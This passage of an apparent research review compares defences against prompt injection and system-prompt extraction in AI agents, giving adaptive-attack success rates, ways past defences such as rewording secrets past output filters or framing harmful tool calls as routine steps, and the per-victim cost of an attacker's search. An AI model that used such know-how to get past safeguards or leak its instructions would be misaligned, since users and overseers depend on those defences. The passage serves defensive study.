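| Defence | Round of first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by a pattern list and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter, alone or with all the other defences | None in 500 rounds |

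The input screen used the generator's own model as a verifier, and an attack got past it after about 390 attempts. Successes tended to come suddenly after many rounds of near-zero scores, so a short test would have missed them. The defence with rules on both input and output had leaked only a few words of its prompt after 25 rounds.

The output filter is code that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the configurations that used it. However, their scoring looked for the same exact text as the filter, so a reply that encoded or reworded a secret could have passed the filter and still counted as safe, as they acknowledge. The lead organisation, Swept AI, also sells this kind of testing.

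The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is too strong. With all the defences except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Leaking a single secret word for word would have scored 0.30, so no attack did that. A longer campaign might have succeeded, but combining the imperfect defences clearly made the attacker's job harder.

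Still, the output filter has a real advantage. The defender knows the secret in advance, so the software only has to compare strings.

Whether an action is legitimate usually depends on facts outside the action. In the browser example, software that blocked every message containing the user's email address would stop the hijacked comment, but it would also stop the event registration form, which needs the same address. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to know what the user wanted and whether the recipient is genuine. A list of forbidden strings doesn't contain that information, and a model that tries to infer it can make mistakes that an attacker can search for.

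### Newer defences and outside testers

Later studies have generally found smaller increases in attack success than Nasr and colleagues did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. With Qwen3 4B as the agent, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Results varied widely between defences and between attackers. The next table gives the success rate for a fixed attack, then for an adaptive one. The results for combined defences come from *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

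| Defence | Tested by | What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | Zhang and colleagues | Description of the design, feedback over ten rounds | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| DeAction, an action checker, with an agent using screenshots only | Zhang and colleagues | Same | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| DRIFT, which combines planned actions with a language-model judge | Ma and colleagues | Successes only, six rounds | 2.6% → 6.4% |
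| Progent, which checks tool calls in code | Narisetty and colleagues | Knowledge of the design, no revision | 4.2% → 2.6% |
| Four combined defences | Chen and colleagues | Knowledge of the defences and their order | 0.0% → 8.0% |
| Two combined defences | Chen and colleagues | Same | 0.4% → 8.0% |

SnapGuard's good initial result came largely from checking how visually complex a page was, and the refined pages passed that check. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a different detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The retrained detector blocked all of their original attacks but raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pages with similar pop-ups. They don't report whether a new adaptive search could beat the retrained version.

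Progent is the most encouraging case, but the test was weak. Its software allows or blocks each tool call according to rules that a language model writes and updates. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their attack at that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step. This seems to have made the agent less likely to obey, which fits the argument that it is hard to make one text serve two goals. However, they used a single handwritten template and a small agent model, and they did not revise the attack after failures. When Ma and colleagues did search for attacks that work against Progent, they reached a 7.7% success rate with GPT-4o-mini. They found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models they tested.

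Attack success alone is not enough to judge a system. The four combined defences blocked every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 80% when undefended. The two combined defences, which marked the boundaries of outside content and restricted the agent's tools, let it complete 77.5% of its tasks and worked equally well against the adaptive attack. Adding more checks therefore removed nearly all of the system's usefulness without making it harder to attack.

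Some of these testers helped build the defences they tested. Ma and colleagues include developers of PIGuard and DRIFT, which if anything makes their attacks on those two more credible. But they also built ROPE, another defence that did well in their test, so somebody else should try to break it. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that checks whether outside text caused a tool call. It reports that adaptive attacks, even with 500 queries per case, succeeded much less often against this defence than against its rivals, but the defence's own developers ran the test. The paper also acknowledges that the defence struggles when the injected goal matches the user's task, because the outside text then doesn't have to cause anything unusual.

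There is less evidence for several designs in everyday use. The Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code's auto mode used attacks optimised against an older model, not against auto mode's classifier. There seems to be no published test of ActGuard, PlanGuard or Chrome's critic by outsiders who knew the design and could revise their attacks against it.

### What it is worth to raise the attacker's costs

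A defender can reply that real attackers can't make hundreds of attempts without risk. Each failure may alert somebody, and the attacker may learn little from it. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) therefore suggests that a defence should slow an attacker's learning as well as reduce how often attacks succeed.

Some evidence suggests that imperfect checks help against attackers who adapt. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a checker for medical systems built from several agents. The attacker could rewrite the injection after each answer, but saw only the final answer and didn't know about the checker. The attacks reached their target in 54% to 84% of cases without the checker and 27% to 35% with it. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on, but only 0.4% did when MELON was added. People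 eventually beat MELON too, so it only made them search much longer for a working attack. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of the six models. The MELON and PromptGuard comparisons cover a single task, and different people put in different amounts of effort.

The number of attempts matters for generators too. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. Some targets evidently take many more attempts to break than others, so limiting an attacker to a few attempts could prevent many successes.

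The difficulty is that attackers can often practise where the defender isn't looking. Anyone can install a public browser assistant, set up a test account and refine an injection there before putting it on a real page. If the search takes n attempts at a cost of c each and the result works on m users, the search costs

nc / m

per victim. A search of 1,000 attempts at 10 cents each costs $100, or one cent per victim if it works on 10,000 people. The defender can raise n with a better verifier, but m may be very large for a popular product. A company's internal agent is in a better position, because outsiders can't easily copy its tools, data and rules. They may still be able to practise on a similar model and hope that the attack transfers.

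Attackers are also improving. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 cooperating agents search for injections in 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on any of three older Gemini Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. The researchers had switched off Google's separate defences, so these results measure only how well the generator resists injections on its own. The attackers were also trying to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, which an action checker should be able to reject fairly easily.
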